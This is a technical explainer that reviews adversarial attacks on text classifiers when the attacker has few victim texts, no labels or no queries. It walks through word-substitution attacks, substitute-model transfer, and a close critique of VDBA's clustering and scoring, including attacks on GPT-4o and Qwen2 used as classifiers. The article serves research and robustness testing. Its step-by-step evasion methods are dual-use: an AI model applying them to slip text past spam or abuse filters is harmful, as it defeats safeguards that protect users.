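# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers with few victim texts or little knowledge of the target

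## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and what an attacker may not know

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing a label from a list. Email services use classifiers to filter out spam, websites to find abusive comments, and shops to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label, although a person would still read it the same way.

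Most published attacks rely on a copy of the classifier, its training data, or the ability to submit thousands of texts and see the results. An outside attacker may have only a handful of texts and a rough idea of what the classifier is for. How well an attack can still work depends on which information is missing, but papers use the same terms, such as "black-box" and "few-shot", for quite different situations.

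### What a classifier outputs

Most current text classifiers are neural networks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, give the usual notation. A text is a sequence of tokens x = [x₀, x₁, …, xₙ], where a token is a word or part of a word. The classifier f turns the sequence into C scores, one for each of C possible labels, and the predicted label is the one with the highest score:

y = arg max f(x)

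The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a review such as "The soup was cold and the waiter forgot us", a classifier with three labels might output 0.90 for negative, 0.07 for neutral and 0.03 for positive. The full list of probabilities is called the soft label, and the most probable label, here "negative", is called the hard label.

An attacker can learn much more from soft labels than from hard ones. If a small change to the review lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.55, an attacker who sees the soft label can tell that the change helped. The hard label is still "negative", so it gives no sign of progress. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, point out that outsiders more often get labels than probabilities, and that labels carry less information about what the model has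 learned.

### When a changed text counts as an adversarial example

The classifier under attack is the victim model, f_v, and a text that the attacker wants it to misclassify is a victim text. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*, set two conditions on a changed text x̃:

f_v(x̃) ≠ f_v(x) and sim(x̃, x) ≥ ε

The predicted label has to change, and the similarity between the two texts has to stay at or above a threshold ε. To measure similarity, a separate language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

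sim(x̃, x) = e(x) · e(x̃) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x̃)‖)

Identical texts score 1. The threshold is the researcher's choice: Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, set it at 0.85, and Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, at 0.94. (Wenqiang Wang is first author of all three 2025 papers. Their methods are CEMA, VDBA and TDOA, in the order just given, and those names are the easiest way to keep them apart.)

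Any wrong label satisfies the condition above, so the attack is untargeted. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as changing a one-star prediction to five stars. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) also compares the new prediction with the correct label, and requires that the model classified the original text correctly. The two definitions agree on texts the model gets right.

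The similarity condition is needed because an attack without it can change the correct answer. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested such an attack on a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence said that a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second said that he has a device near his mouth, which follows. One version of the attack changed the ending to "near his car", and the model's prediction moved from "follows" to "neutral". Neutral is the correct answer for the changed sentence, so the model made no mistake. A cosine threshold should catch such cases, though imperfectly, as "Judging whether a reported success rate is real" explains.

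SemAttack gives a more convincing example. A reviewer had complained that a business needed to hire "experienced" sales staff who were mature enough to handle questions. When Wang and colleagues replaced "experienced" with "skilled", a classifier built on the language model BERT changed the review's rating from the most negative of five to the most positive, which no reader would do. Across their tests, the method cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 70.6% to 2.4% while replacing fewer than 5% of the words.

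### A word-substitution attack, step by step

The common attack on text finds the words that the prediction depends on and replaces them with synonyms. For example, before the attack, a two-label classifier might assign a 0.94 probability of negative to the sentence "Mike hates this awful food", which is adapted from an illustration in the TDOA paper. The probabilities in this example are invented.

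The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the original label falls. For a word wᵢ,

score(wᵢ) = P(negative | full sentence) − P(negative | sentence without wᵢ)

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mike | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| hates | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| this | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| awful | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| food | 0.92 | 0.02 |

"Hates" has the highest score, so the attacker looks up synonyms and tries each one in the sentence. Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.91 with "detests", 0.85 with "loathes" and 0.68 with "abhors". The attacker keeps "abhors" and checks the label and the similarity. The label is still negative, so the attacker moves on to "awful". "Terrible" gives 0.66, "dreadful" 0.57 and "unpalatable" 0.44. "Unpalatable" therefore raises the probability of "positive" to 0.56, and the label flips. If "Mike abhors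 this unpalatable food" is still similar enough to the original, the attack has succeeded.

A query is one text sent to the victim model to see its output. The attack took twelve queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and six for the synonyms. A 200-word review would need 200 queries for the deletions alone.

In TDOA, Wang and colleagues change the score to measure the rise in the probability of the label furthest in meaning from the text, instead of the fall in the probability of the original label. With two labels the measures are identical, because one label gains whatever probability the other loses. With three or more, they can rank the words differently.

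Scoring the words and choosing among the synonyms both require probabilities, while checking whether the attack has worked requires only the label. An attacker who sees only hard labels would get "negative" back from all five deletions above, so every score would be zero.

No step requires gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the model's error changes as the numbers representing each word change, and computing it requires the model's internal parameters. With gradients, an attacker can identify promising substitutions throughout a sentence in one calculation instead of trying each one. To measure this benefit, Zhang and colleagues built two versions of their attack, one of which used gradients to choose candidate words. On 1,000 film reviews from IMDB, the version without gradients succeeded 98.7% of the time and called the victim model about 1,372 times on average. The version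 with gradients succeeded 99.9% of the time with about 748 calls. The comparison is slightly uneven because the gradient version could only replace words, while the other could also insert and delete them. Still, gradients roughly halved the number of calls. They raised the success rate only slightly, but with up to 6,000 calls allowed, it was already close to 100% without them.

Attackers who see only hard labels need a different method. According to the CEMA paper, HQA-attack starts from a text with many words already changed, restores as many of the original words as it can, and then looks for better synonyms for the rest. The label is enough for this because the attacker only has to know at each step whether the text is still misclassified.

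### Names for degrees of access

Attack settings are usually named for what the attacker needs to know. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a soft-label setting, the attacker sees probabilities, and in a hard-label setting, only the predicted label. "Black-box" covers both of these, so the term is a poor guide to how hard an attack was. Na and colleagues use "hard black-box" for the setting in which the attacker sees no output of the victim model before the attack.

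An attack's success does not always fall when it has less information about the target. Wang and colleagues ran a range of older attacks on a BERT model that can give a text several emotion labels, and measured the average share of the original labels that each attack removed. DeepWordBug, which uses probabilities, removed 34%. TextBugger, which uses gradients as well, removed 32%. Leap, the best of the older hard-label attacks in that test, removed 25%. But Leap also used about 10 queries per text against 21 for DeepWordBug, so some of the gap between them may come from the number of queries rather than the information available to each attack.

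Researchers also disagree about how to classify some attacks. CT-GAT rewrites a text with a model trained beforehand on a large collection of adversarial examples. The TDOA comparison lists it among the attacks that use the victim model's probabilities, while Na and colleagues list it as requiring neither probabilities nor labels. Someone judging a claim about an attack should therefore check what the attacker had access to in the experiment, rather than rely on the name of the setting.

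### Substitute models and transfer

An attacker who cannot get probabilities or gradients from the victim model can get them from a substitute model (called a "surrogate" in some papers), which is a classifier that the attacker trains and attacks in place of the victim model. It runs on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker can query it freely and compute its gradients. The attacker then sends the finished example to the victim model. If the victim model misclassifies it too, the example has transferred.

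Papernot and colleagues were the first to show that this could work against a model on someone else's servers, when the attacker sees only its labels and has no large training set. They worked with images. They uploaded 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on them and kept its internals hidden. Then, taking the attacker's part, they collected a small starting set, either 150 digits from the test data or 100 digits that they drew themselves on a laptop trackpad. The attack repeats a short loop:

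1. Query the victim model for the label of every image in the set.
2. Train the substitute on those images and labels.
3. Make a new image from each old one by nudging it in the direction in which the substitute's output for its label changes fastest, and add the new images to the set.

The set doubles each round, so after six rounds the 100 drawn digits had become 6,400 images. The nudges place the new images where the model's output is changing, which is where it matters most that the substitute matches the victim model. The researchers then made adversarial examples on the substitute and sent them to MetaMind, which misclassified up to 84.24% of them. Similar attacks on models at Amazon and Google reached misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

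A less prominent result in the paper matters more to an attacker with little data, because it shows that an inaccurate substitute can still produce adversarial examples that transfer. The substitute that began from the trackpad digits classified only 67% of real test digits correctly, against 81.20% for the one that began from test data. Its adversarial examples still transferred almost as well, at 78.72%. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes transferred as well as the other two or better. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a substitute's accuracy is not strongly linked to its usefulness to an attacker. The substitute does have to place the boundaries between classes roughly where the victim model does.

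The headline rates depend on how much the attacker may change the input. In one of their calibration runs, on a model trained in-house, the transfer rate was 22.35% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range and 85.22% when it could change by up to half. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the change, which for text has to be measured by the similarity score.

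The substitute can be a different kind of model from the victim. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), found that neural networks and logistic regression (a much simpler statistical classifier) could stand in for every type of model they studied except decision trees. Transfer also happens with text. Wang and colleagues report that SemAttack examples made with full access to one model kept a success rate above 90% in two settings without that access.

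One part of the recipe does not carry over to text, because words cannot be changed in small numerical steps the way pixel values can. An attacker on a text classifier therefore generally needs real sentences, called auxiliary texts, to train a substitute on. The attacks in later sections differ largely in where they get these texts.

### Attacks with no queries at all

Papernot's attacker had no inside knowledge of the model but could query it as often as the query budget allowed. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020), Li, Guo and Chen describe an attacker who has no access to the model or its training set and cannot make queries. This attacker has only a few labelled images of the same general kind that the victim model handles. Li and colleagues call this the "no-box" setting and credit the term to *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). ZOO is not a no-box attack,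 because it estimates gradients by querying the model, and Li and colleagues knew of no practical no-box attack before their own.

Li and colleagues allowed at most 20 images, from two classes, to train each substitute. An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images mostly memorises them, and its adversarial examples hardly transfer. Eight well-known image classifiers still classified 81.29% of these examples correctly on average. Li and colleagues instead picked one image from each class as a prototype and trained the substitute to output that prototype for any image of the class, which requires learning what distinguishes the two classes. With the same 20 images, this method reduced the eight classifiers' average accuracy to 33.94%. Examples made on a standard network trained with the full set of 1.2 million images reduced it to 36.26%, a slightly worse result for the attacker.

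This result can't be assumed to hold for text, because the attack could change every pixel of an image by up to a tenth of its range, while a text attacker can change only a few words. But it shows that a small sample can be enough for transfer if the attacker trains the substitute on a suitable task.

Later work tightened the definition. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines the no-box attacker as someone who has neither the target model's training data nor its outputs, only some samples that the model very probably classifies correctly. The sample must also be small, because an attacker with as many examples as the model's owner could train a near copy of it, and lacking the original training data would hardly matter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*,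 went further and trained no substitute model. They described a recent earlier attempt as no-box only "in a loose sense".

### Six things an attacker may lack

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) treated three restrictions on the attacker separately: a limited number of queries, access to only some of the probabilities, and access to only the label. The same separation is useful for text, with a few more restrictions added.

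**Victim texts.** An attacker always has the text they want to change by the time they change it, but the number of such texts they can learn from beforehand varies. It could be two thousand or one.

**Training data** are the texts and labels the victim model learned from. They are different from the victim texts. Owners of commercial classifiers rarely publish their training data, but an attacker who has it can train a close substitute for the victim model without querying it.

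**Subject area and task.** The subject area might be film reviews or bank complaints, and the task might be classifying sentiment or topic. Together with the labels, these make up the target's attributes. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can often infer them from a single victim text and then collect similar material online. This seems right for the subject area but less certain for the task, because the same bank complaint could go to a sentiment classifier or to one that routes it to a department.

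The attacker may not know how many labels there are or what they are called. A language model used as a classifier can even output a label that is not on the predefined list.

**Outputs.** Gradients, probabilities, labels or nothing, as above.

Services charge for queries, cap them and may notice unusual numbers of them. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini, since superseded, had a limit of 50 messages a day. Papers also count queries differently. CEMA's figure of 100 queries is a total, while TDOA's figure of one query per text leaves out the queries the attacker first uses to label 50 texts for training the substitute.

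An attacker can have a lot of one of these and little of another. Someone with the full training data and no queries may be better placed than someone with a thousand queries and nothing else, so the table below is ordered only roughly from more information to less.

| Situation | What the attacker sees of the victim model | Queries | Data in hand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Parameters, gradients, probabilities, labels | No limit | Victim texts, often training data | Gradient version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues |
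| Soft-label | Probabilities and labels | Tens to thousands per text | Victim texts | DeepWordBug |
| Hard-label | Labels | Tens to thousands per text | Victim texts | HQA-attack, Leap |
| Few queries | Labels or other final outputs | About 100 in total | Victim texts and a small set of auxiliary texts | CEMA, by Wang and colleagues |
| Training data only | Nothing | None | The victim model's training data, or a model trained on it | The 1.2-million-image comparison by Li and colleagues |
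| Small labelled sample | Nothing | None | Up to 20 labelled examples | No-box attack by Li and colleagues |
| Victim texts only | Nothing | None | Victim texts without labels | VDBA, by Wang and colleagues |
| Attributes only | Nothing | None | One victim text, plus public texts of a similar kind | VDBA's "one-shot" test |
| Task only | Nothing | None | The text to be changed, plus a public dataset for the same task | Q-FAKER, by Na and colleagues |

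Q-FAKER's attacker, in the bottom row, knows nothing about the victim model beyond its task and gets a single attempt at each text, but still needs plenty of data. Na and colleagues report using about 200,000 examples from datasets for the target tasks to prepare the attack. Assuming access to such data is reasonable for a common task such as spam detection, which has public datasets, but probably not for a company's private scheme of labels.

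### What "few-shot" and "zero-shot" refer to

In machine learning a "shot" is usually one example, and the trouble is that papers on these attacks count different things as examples.

In the VDBA paper, a shot is a victim text. "Many-shot" means all of them, 2,210 film-review sentences in one dataset and 2,000 Twitter messages in the other, and "few-shot" means 5, 10, 20 or 40. "One-shot" stretches the term, because the attacker still learns from many texts, though not from victim texts. A single text cannot be sorted into groups, so Wang and colleagues use the victim text only to identify the attributes of the target and then train on a whole public dataset of related texts.

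The CEMA paper uses "few-shot" to describe an attack with 100 queries. The TDOA paper also applies the word to auxiliary data. In the sense most familiar to users of language models, shots are worked examples with their labels in the prompt. Where the CEMA and TDOA experiments use a language model as a classifier, the prompt lists the permitted labels and contains no worked examples, so the victim model is a zero-shot classifier however many texts or queries the attacker has.

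In "Attacking with unlabelled victim texts and no queries" and "How success changes with fewer texts and mismatched training data", a shot is a victim text. The attacker in "Attacking when only the task is known" has no victim texts and trains on public data, so there are no shots in that sense. In "What a few queries to the victim model add", a shot is a query. "When the set of output labels is unknown or varies" uses the prompt sense, and the language models under attack there are zero-shot classifiers. Elsewhere, "few-shot" on its own means few victim texts.

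## Attacking with unlabelled victim texts and no queries

*No Query, No Access*, posted by Wang and colleagues in May 2025, describes an attack for someone who has the texts they want to change but has no labels for them, has no training data, and cannot query the victim model. The Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack (VDBA) sorts the victim texts into groups by meaning, trains substitute models to tell the groups apart, and attacks the substitutes. On two standard datasets, between 42% and 52% of the resulting texts changed the victim model's label.

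Earlier attacks without queries assumed the attacker had somewhat more information. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), the attacker has the examples to be changed and a reference dataset similar to the target model's training data. Li and colleagues' no-box attack on image classifiers needed no such dataset and used at most 20 images per substitute model. The attacker still had to know which of two classes each image belonged to. This attack cut the accuracy of Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition system to 15.40%. VDBA needs neither a reference dataset nor labels, but its main experiments use far more than 20 examples.

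No peer-reviewed version of VDBA seems to exist. In October 2025 the computer-science bibliography dblp listed its paper, *No Query, No Access*, only as a preprint. As of June 2026, Wenqiang Wang's page in the ACL Anthology, which collects papers from the main language-processing conferences, listed three papers, including CEMA but not VDBA. A journal or a conference outside the Anthology could still have accepted it, but for now the results below rest on the researchers' own account.

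### The procedure

VDBA has six steps:

1. Convert every victim text into an embedding with a publicly available language model.
2. Split the embeddings into two clusters and number the clusters 0 and 1.
3. Train a substitute model to predict the cluster number from the text.
4. Split each cluster in two again, train further substitutes on the new numbers, and repeat.
5. Run five existing attacks on every substitute, which gives a pool of altered versions of each text.
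6. Pick one version with a scoring formula and send it to the victim model.

Steps 1 and 2 replace the missing labels. A standard algorithm called K-means splits the texts into two groups. It places two centres among the embeddings, assigns each text to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its texts. It repeats the assigning and moving until no text changes groups. The invented embeddings below have two numbers each. Real ones have hundreds, but the algorithm works the same way.

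| Sentence | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Mike hates this awful food | (−0.8, 0.1) |
| The soup was cold | (−0.6, 0.3) |
| We had a lovely evening | (0.7, 0.2) |
| The waiter was charming | (0.9, 0.4) |

Suppose the two centres start on the first two sentences. Both favourable sentences are nearer to the second centre, so the first pass groups the sentence about cold soup with those about the lovely evening and the charming waiter. That centre then moves to the average of its three sentences, (0.33, 0.30). The soup sentence is now 0.93 away from it and 0.28 away from the other centre, so it switches. No sentence changes group after that, and the algorithm has separated the complaints from the compliments without using any labels.

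The cluster numbers serve as pseudo-labels. The attacker does not know that cluster 0 means "negative", but an untargeted attack does not require this knowledge. A substitute model trained on these pseudo-labels provides the probabilities and gradients needed for a word-substitution attack.

### What the clusters follow

The clusters help only if they are related to the victim model's labels. In the TDOA paper, Wang and colleagues rely on what they call the cluster assumption, that texts with similar meanings lie close together in the embedding space. This seems reasonable, but texts can be similar in more than one way. A set of film reviews might divide into favourable and unfavourable, or into reviews of comedies and reviews of horror films. If it divides by genre, the attacker's substitute will recognise genres, and moving a review across that boundary may not affect a sentiment classifier.

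None of the six steps detects this problem, because the attacker has no labels to check the clusters against. An attacker who has guessed the task could read twenty texts from each cluster to see whether the clusters differ in the right way for that task, and try another embedding model if they don't.

The mix of classes among the victim texts also matters. Datasets such as SST5, a collection of film-review sentences with five labels from very negative to very positive, contain texts from every class, so K-means can split them by class. A spammer's victim texts are all spam, so clustering them can only separate one kind of spam from another. To locate the boundary they need to cross, between spam and ordinary mail, the spammer would have to add ordinary messages from elsewhere. The published success rates are therefore more informative about attackers with varied texts than about attackers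 whose texts all get the same label.

### Why crossing a coarse boundary might be enough

VDBA uses two clusters as a crude approximation of a classifier with five or six labels. It relies on the hypothesis that a text altered enough to move from one cluster to the other will usually also get a different label from the classifier.

In one situation this is simply true. Suppose every fine label y belongs to exactly one coarse label g(y), so that "joy" and "love" both belong to "positive". Then

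g(f_v(x̃)) ≠ g(f_v(x)) implies f_v(x̃) ≠ f_v(x)

for the same reason that someone who has left the country has also left the city. The TDOA paper, which names this the "Coarse-Grained Label Transfer Attack Hypothesis", gives an example. One classifier labels a sentence with joy, surprise and love, and a language model labels the same sentence "happy". All four labels are positive, so a change that really makes the sentence neutral or negative should remove every one of them, and the attacker need not know which labels the target uses.

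The implication fails when texts with the same fine label fall on both sides of the coarse boundary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this happens with neutral texts. K-means produces only two clusters here, so a sentence like "The film runs for two hours" has to go into one of them, probably close to the edge. A small change can move it into the other cluster, which counts as a success against the substitute, but the attack fails because the victim model still labels the sentence neutral.

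Re-clustering is meant to reduce such failures. Suppose sentiment is a single scale from 0 to 1, and the victim model gives each of its five labels a fifth of it, so that "negative" runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and "neutral" from 0.4 to 0.6. If K-means always splits a group in the middle, the first split falls at 0.5, the second round adds splits at 0.25 and 0.75, and the third adds 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

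| Change to the text | Substitute boundary crossed | Victim model's label | Attack works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.5, from round one | Negative to neutral | Yes |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.5, from round one | Neutral to neutral | No |
| 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.375, from round three | Neutral to negative | Yes |
| 0.36 to 0.39 | 0.375, from round three | Negative to negative | No |

An attack using the first substitute fails on the neutral text at 0.45. A substitute from the third round has a boundary close to the real edge of "neutral", and an attack using it moves the same text to "negative" with a change of the same size. But the new boundary also falls inside the "negative" range, where crossing it doesn't change the victim model's label, as the last row shows. With more rounds, more of the victim model's boundaries have a substitute boundary nearby, but the substitute also has more boundaries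 that match none of the victim model's.

An attacker using a coarse substitute can also miss some easy successes. On a five-label scale, moving a review from "very negative" to "negative" changes its label, but the first substitute doesn't detect this because both labels lie on the same side of the first split. An attacker who uses only that substitute may keep altering words after the attack would already have worked.

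The hypothesis is better read as a tendency than a rule. If crossing a substitute's boundary always changed the victim model's label, VDBA would succeed on nearly every text for which it found a crossing, but it succeeds on about half. A direct test would measure, for each round of clustering, what share of the texts that crossed a substitute's boundary also changed label on the victim model.

Wang and colleagues report three rounds and eight substitute models, but their formula for the number of models does not give eight. If each split produces one model, the three rounds produce one, two and four models, which makes seven. Three rounds leave eight groups, so Wang and colleagues may have counted groups instead of models. One model more or less probably has little effect on the success rate, but anyone reproducing the attack will have to decide which number to use.

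### Choosing one candidate without feedback

With five attacks and eight substitutes, VDBA can produce up to 40 altered versions of a text. It sends only one, and has to choose it without any sign of how the victim model will react. The choice depends on the candidate's similarity to the original text and on its drop, which is the fall in the substitute's probability for the text's original cluster. The candidate's score is

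score = 3 × drop + 1 × similarity

and a candidate is eligible only if its drop reaches 0.35 and its similarity reaches 0.85. Four made-up candidates for the same sentence show how this works.

| Candidate | Drop | Similarity | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.70 | Chosen |
| B | 0.55 | 0.97 | 2.62 | Eligible, but scores lower |
| C | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.88 | Excluded, drop too small |
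| D | 0.75 | 0.82 | 3.07 | Excluded, similarity too low |

Candidate D would have won without the similarity threshold. Candidate B reads more like the original than A does and loses anyway.

B's lower score is typical, because similarity has little effect on the score once a candidate is eligible. The formula multiplies the drop by three, so an extra drop of 0.05 adds as much as raising the similarity from 0.85, the lowest allowed, to 1. A version with a drop of 0.65 and a similarity of 0.85 scores 2.80, while one with a drop of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.99 scores 2.79. In practice, VDBA picks the candidate that changes the substitute's output most and uses similarity to choose between candidates with nearly equal drops, so it relies mainly on the 0.85 threshold to keep the meaning intact.

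A candidate can meet the drop threshold without moving the text to another cluster. If the probability of the original cluster falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the drop of 0.40 is large enough, but the substitute still places the text in its original cluster. If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the text has changed clusters, but the drop is too small and the candidate is ineligible. The threshold therefore excludes some successful crossings by texts that started near the boundary, such as the neutral sentence about the two-hour film. That may be sensible, because crossings by these texts are the least likely to correspond to a change in the victim model's output.

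Choosing the candidate with the largest drop is also risky, because the largest of 40 drops may come from a quirk of the substitute, such as an odd reaction to a rare synonym. Effects that depend on such quirks are the least likely to transfer. One remedy would be to measure each candidate's drop on substitutes other than the one it was made on.

### What the two theorems establish

Wang and colleagues support the use of many models and many attacks with two theorems. Both assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently of one another, and they establish only that more attempts help. The reasoning is that of repeated coin tosses. If each of n attempts works with probability p, the probability that at least one works is

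1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.10, that comes to 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 98.5% for forty.

VDBA's attempts are unlikely to be independent. All the substitutes learn from the same victim texts, and the clusters they learn come from the same embeddings. The five attacks run on one substitute will often target the same important words. Some texts are also harder to attack than others. Suppose every attempt fails on half of the texts, and each attempt on the other half succeeds with probability 0.20. The average is still 0.10, but now forty attempts produce at least one success for only 50% of the texts, and four hundred attempts would do no better. The theorems are correct under their assumption, but an attacker can't use them to determine which of these two situations applies.

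There is a larger gap between the theorems and the attack. The formula gives the probability that a working version exists somewhere in the pool, whereas VDBA needs the one version it sends to work. *SEP-Attack* (2026), a later transfer attack on text that also uses several substitutes, shows the difference clearly. It builds a set of K candidates and counts the attack as successful if any of them fools the victim model:

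f_v(x̃ₖ) ≠ f_v(x) for at least one k from 1 to K

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is about this kind of success, though it still needs independence. It suits an attacker who can try K times, such as someone who can resubmit a rejected review. VDBA's attacker gets one try, and the success rate is a product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(a working version is in the pool) × P(the score picks a working one, given that there is one)

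Using more models and attacks raises the first factor, the chance that the pool contains a working version of a text. It can lower the second, the chance that the score finds one, because the pool also fills up with failures. A success rate of 52% could come from a pool that contains a working version for 80% of texts and a score that finds one 65% of the time, or from a worse pool and a better score. Even on the same texts, success rates for VDBA and *SEP-Attack* are comparable only if K is 1.

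Someone who runs VDBA against their own classifier can measure both factors, because they can send it the whole pool of candidates. They need to measure how often a randomly chosen candidate works, how often the highest-scoring one does, and how often at least one in the pool does. If the first two rates are close, the scoring formula adds little. If the third is much higher than the second, an attacker allowed a few attempts would do considerably better than VDBA's published results suggest.

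### Results with all the victim texts

The main experiments let the attacker learn from every victim text. On SST5, which has 2,210 sentences, VDBA changed one victim model's label for 52.08% of the texts and another's for 45.03%. On Emotion, which has 2,000 Twitter messages with labels such as joy, anger and fear, the two rates were 43.15% and 42.05%.

The highest of these figures, 52.08%, is a success rate, though the abstract of *No Query, No Access* calls it "an ASR improvement of 52.08%" over earlier methods. The improvement would be that rate minus the rate of the best competing attack, so it would equal 52.08% only if the competing attack never succeeded. The competing attacks also worked under a cap on queries (see "Judging whether a reported success rate is real").

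A success rate of about half is substantial for an attack with no queries and no labels. Attacks that can query freely do much better. The attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded on nearly all its film reviews even without gradients, although those were full-length reviews with two possible labels, while the SST5 texts are single sentences with five. But a limit on queries would not stop VDBA, which also sends no burst of similar texts that the service could detect.

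VDBA never queries the victim model, so an attacker can send the same altered sentences to any classifier. If the researchers sent the same set to both models, the gap of seven percentage points on SST5 reflects a difference between the models. But without queries, an attacker can't adapt when a particular model resists the attack.

This makes it easy to try the attack on language models used as classifiers. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen2, all released in 2024 and since superseded. The highest success rate was 45.99%, within the range for the ordinary classifiers, so much larger models trained on far more text were not clearly safer. One possible reason is that some of the altered sentences had changed in meaning, and a more capable model would also give those a new label. Such sentences are more likely because the formula favours large drops.

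### More rounds of clustering, and their cost

An ablation removes or varies one part of a method to see what it contributes. The most informative one for VDBA varies the number of re-clustering rounds. Against RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, the success rate on SST5 rose from 32.29% to 58.42% as the rounds increased, while average similarity to the original text fell from 0.962 to 0.916.

The rise of 26 percentage points fits the explanation given for re-clustering, that extra boundaries help with texts on which a single substitute fails. But the texts also changed more: their distance from perfect similarity more than doubled, from 0.038 to 0.084. Larger changes alone raised the transfer rate in the image experiments by Papernot and colleagues, and they probably explain some of the gain here. More rounds give the scoring formula more candidates, and it gives more weight to a larger drop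 than to a closer match, so a bigger pool would tend to lower the similarity even if the new substitutes were no better than the first.

The averages alone can't separate the two effects, but comparing success rates among altered texts of equal similarity would. If texts with a similarity of 0.95, for example, succeed more often after several rounds than after one, the extra substitutes are producing better changes. If they succeed equally often, the extra rounds mainly allow larger changes.

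The 58.42% is also higher than both main results on SST5, so the main experiments did not use the setting with the highest success rate. Presumably the researchers accepted a lower rate to keep the texts closer to the originals. Either rate fairly describes VDBA if the similarity is reported with it.

### How little the attacker really has

VDBA's attacker has no access to the victim model, but 2,210 texts is a lot. The no-box definition in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* requires the attacker's sample to be small compared with the victim model's training set. The standard training sets have 8,544 sentences for SST5 and 16,000 for Emotion, so the attacker's texts amount to about a quarter of the first and an eighth of the second. They are also unlabelled, which makes them less useful to the attacker than the same number of training examples. VDBA seems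 to meet the condition, though by a much smaller margin on SST5.

The definition also requires texts that the victim model very probably classifies correctly, since there is little point in attacking a text that it already misclassifies. An attacker without labels or queries cannot check this, so some of the effort is wasted on texts that the model already gets wrong. There may be many of these on a hard task like five-way sentiment classification.

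The victim texts in these experiments also come from the same collections as the standard training sets, so they share a subject, a style and a set of classes with the data the victim model was probably trained on. This is close to ideal for an attacker who has to guess the model's boundaries from the texts alone. An attacker with a few dozen texts, or with texts from a related source, has less information about those boundaries.

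## How success changes with fewer texts and mismatched training data

VDBA still works when the attacker has only five victim texts to learn from, though less well. Wang and colleagues trained the substitutes on 5, 10, 20 or 40 texts and compared the results with those for the full set. They attacked RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. The success rates appear to cover the whole test set, not just the texts the attacker learned from, because a success rate on five texts could only be a multiple of 20%.

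| Victim texts | Emotion, RoBERTa | Emotion, DistilBERT | Emotion, similarity | SST5, RoBERTa | SST5, DistilBERT | SST5, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.55% | 27.35% | 0.929 | 36.53% | 45.27% | 0.903 |
| 10 | 29.75% | 30.00% | 0.923 | 37.66% | 46.36% | 0.906 |
| 20 | 30.15% | 29.30% | 0.923 | 37.51% | 46.06% | 0.902 |
| 40 | 33.25% | 33.30% | 0.916 | 38.51% | 46.61% | 0.905 |
| All | 42.05% | 43.15% | 0.949 | 45.03% | 52.08% | 0.950 |

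With five texts, the attack on Emotion keeps 66% of the success rate it has with all the texts against RoBERTa, and 63% against DistilBERT. On SST5, it keeps 81% and 87%, respectively. Removing more than 99% of the texts therefore cuts the success rate by about an eighth to just over a third.

These percentages overstate how well the attack works with few texts, because it also changed the texts more. On SST5, similarity was 0.950 with all the sentences and about 0.90 with a few, so the altered sentences were roughly twice as far from a perfect match. A fairer comparison is with four rounds of re-clustering on the full set, which had a similarity of 0.916 and success rates of 58.42% against RoBERTa and 64.49% against DistilBERT. With five texts, the attack keeps only 63% of that RoBERTa rate and 70% of that DistilBERT rate, and its altered sentences are still slightly further from the originals.

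The same correction can be applied to Emotion, where the attack with forty texts had a similarity of 0.916. Four rounds with all the texts had a similarity of 0.913 and success rates of 57.85% and 61.60%. With forty texts, the attack keeps 57% and 54% of those rates, compared with 79% and 77% before the correction. On both datasets, the loss from having few texts is about twice as large as it appears without the correction. An attacker with five texts can't recover this loss by clustering again, because after at most four splits every text is in its own group.

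Using more attack methods can help more than having more texts. When VDBA had all 2,210 SST5 sentences but used only one of its five attack methods, it succeeded against RoBERTa 23.71% of the time and against DistilBERT 31.27%. With only five sentences but all five methods, it did much better, at about the same level of similarity. On Emotion, however, one method with all the texts succeeded about 32% of the time, compared with 27% for five methods with five texts.

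### Why five, ten and twenty texts give similar results

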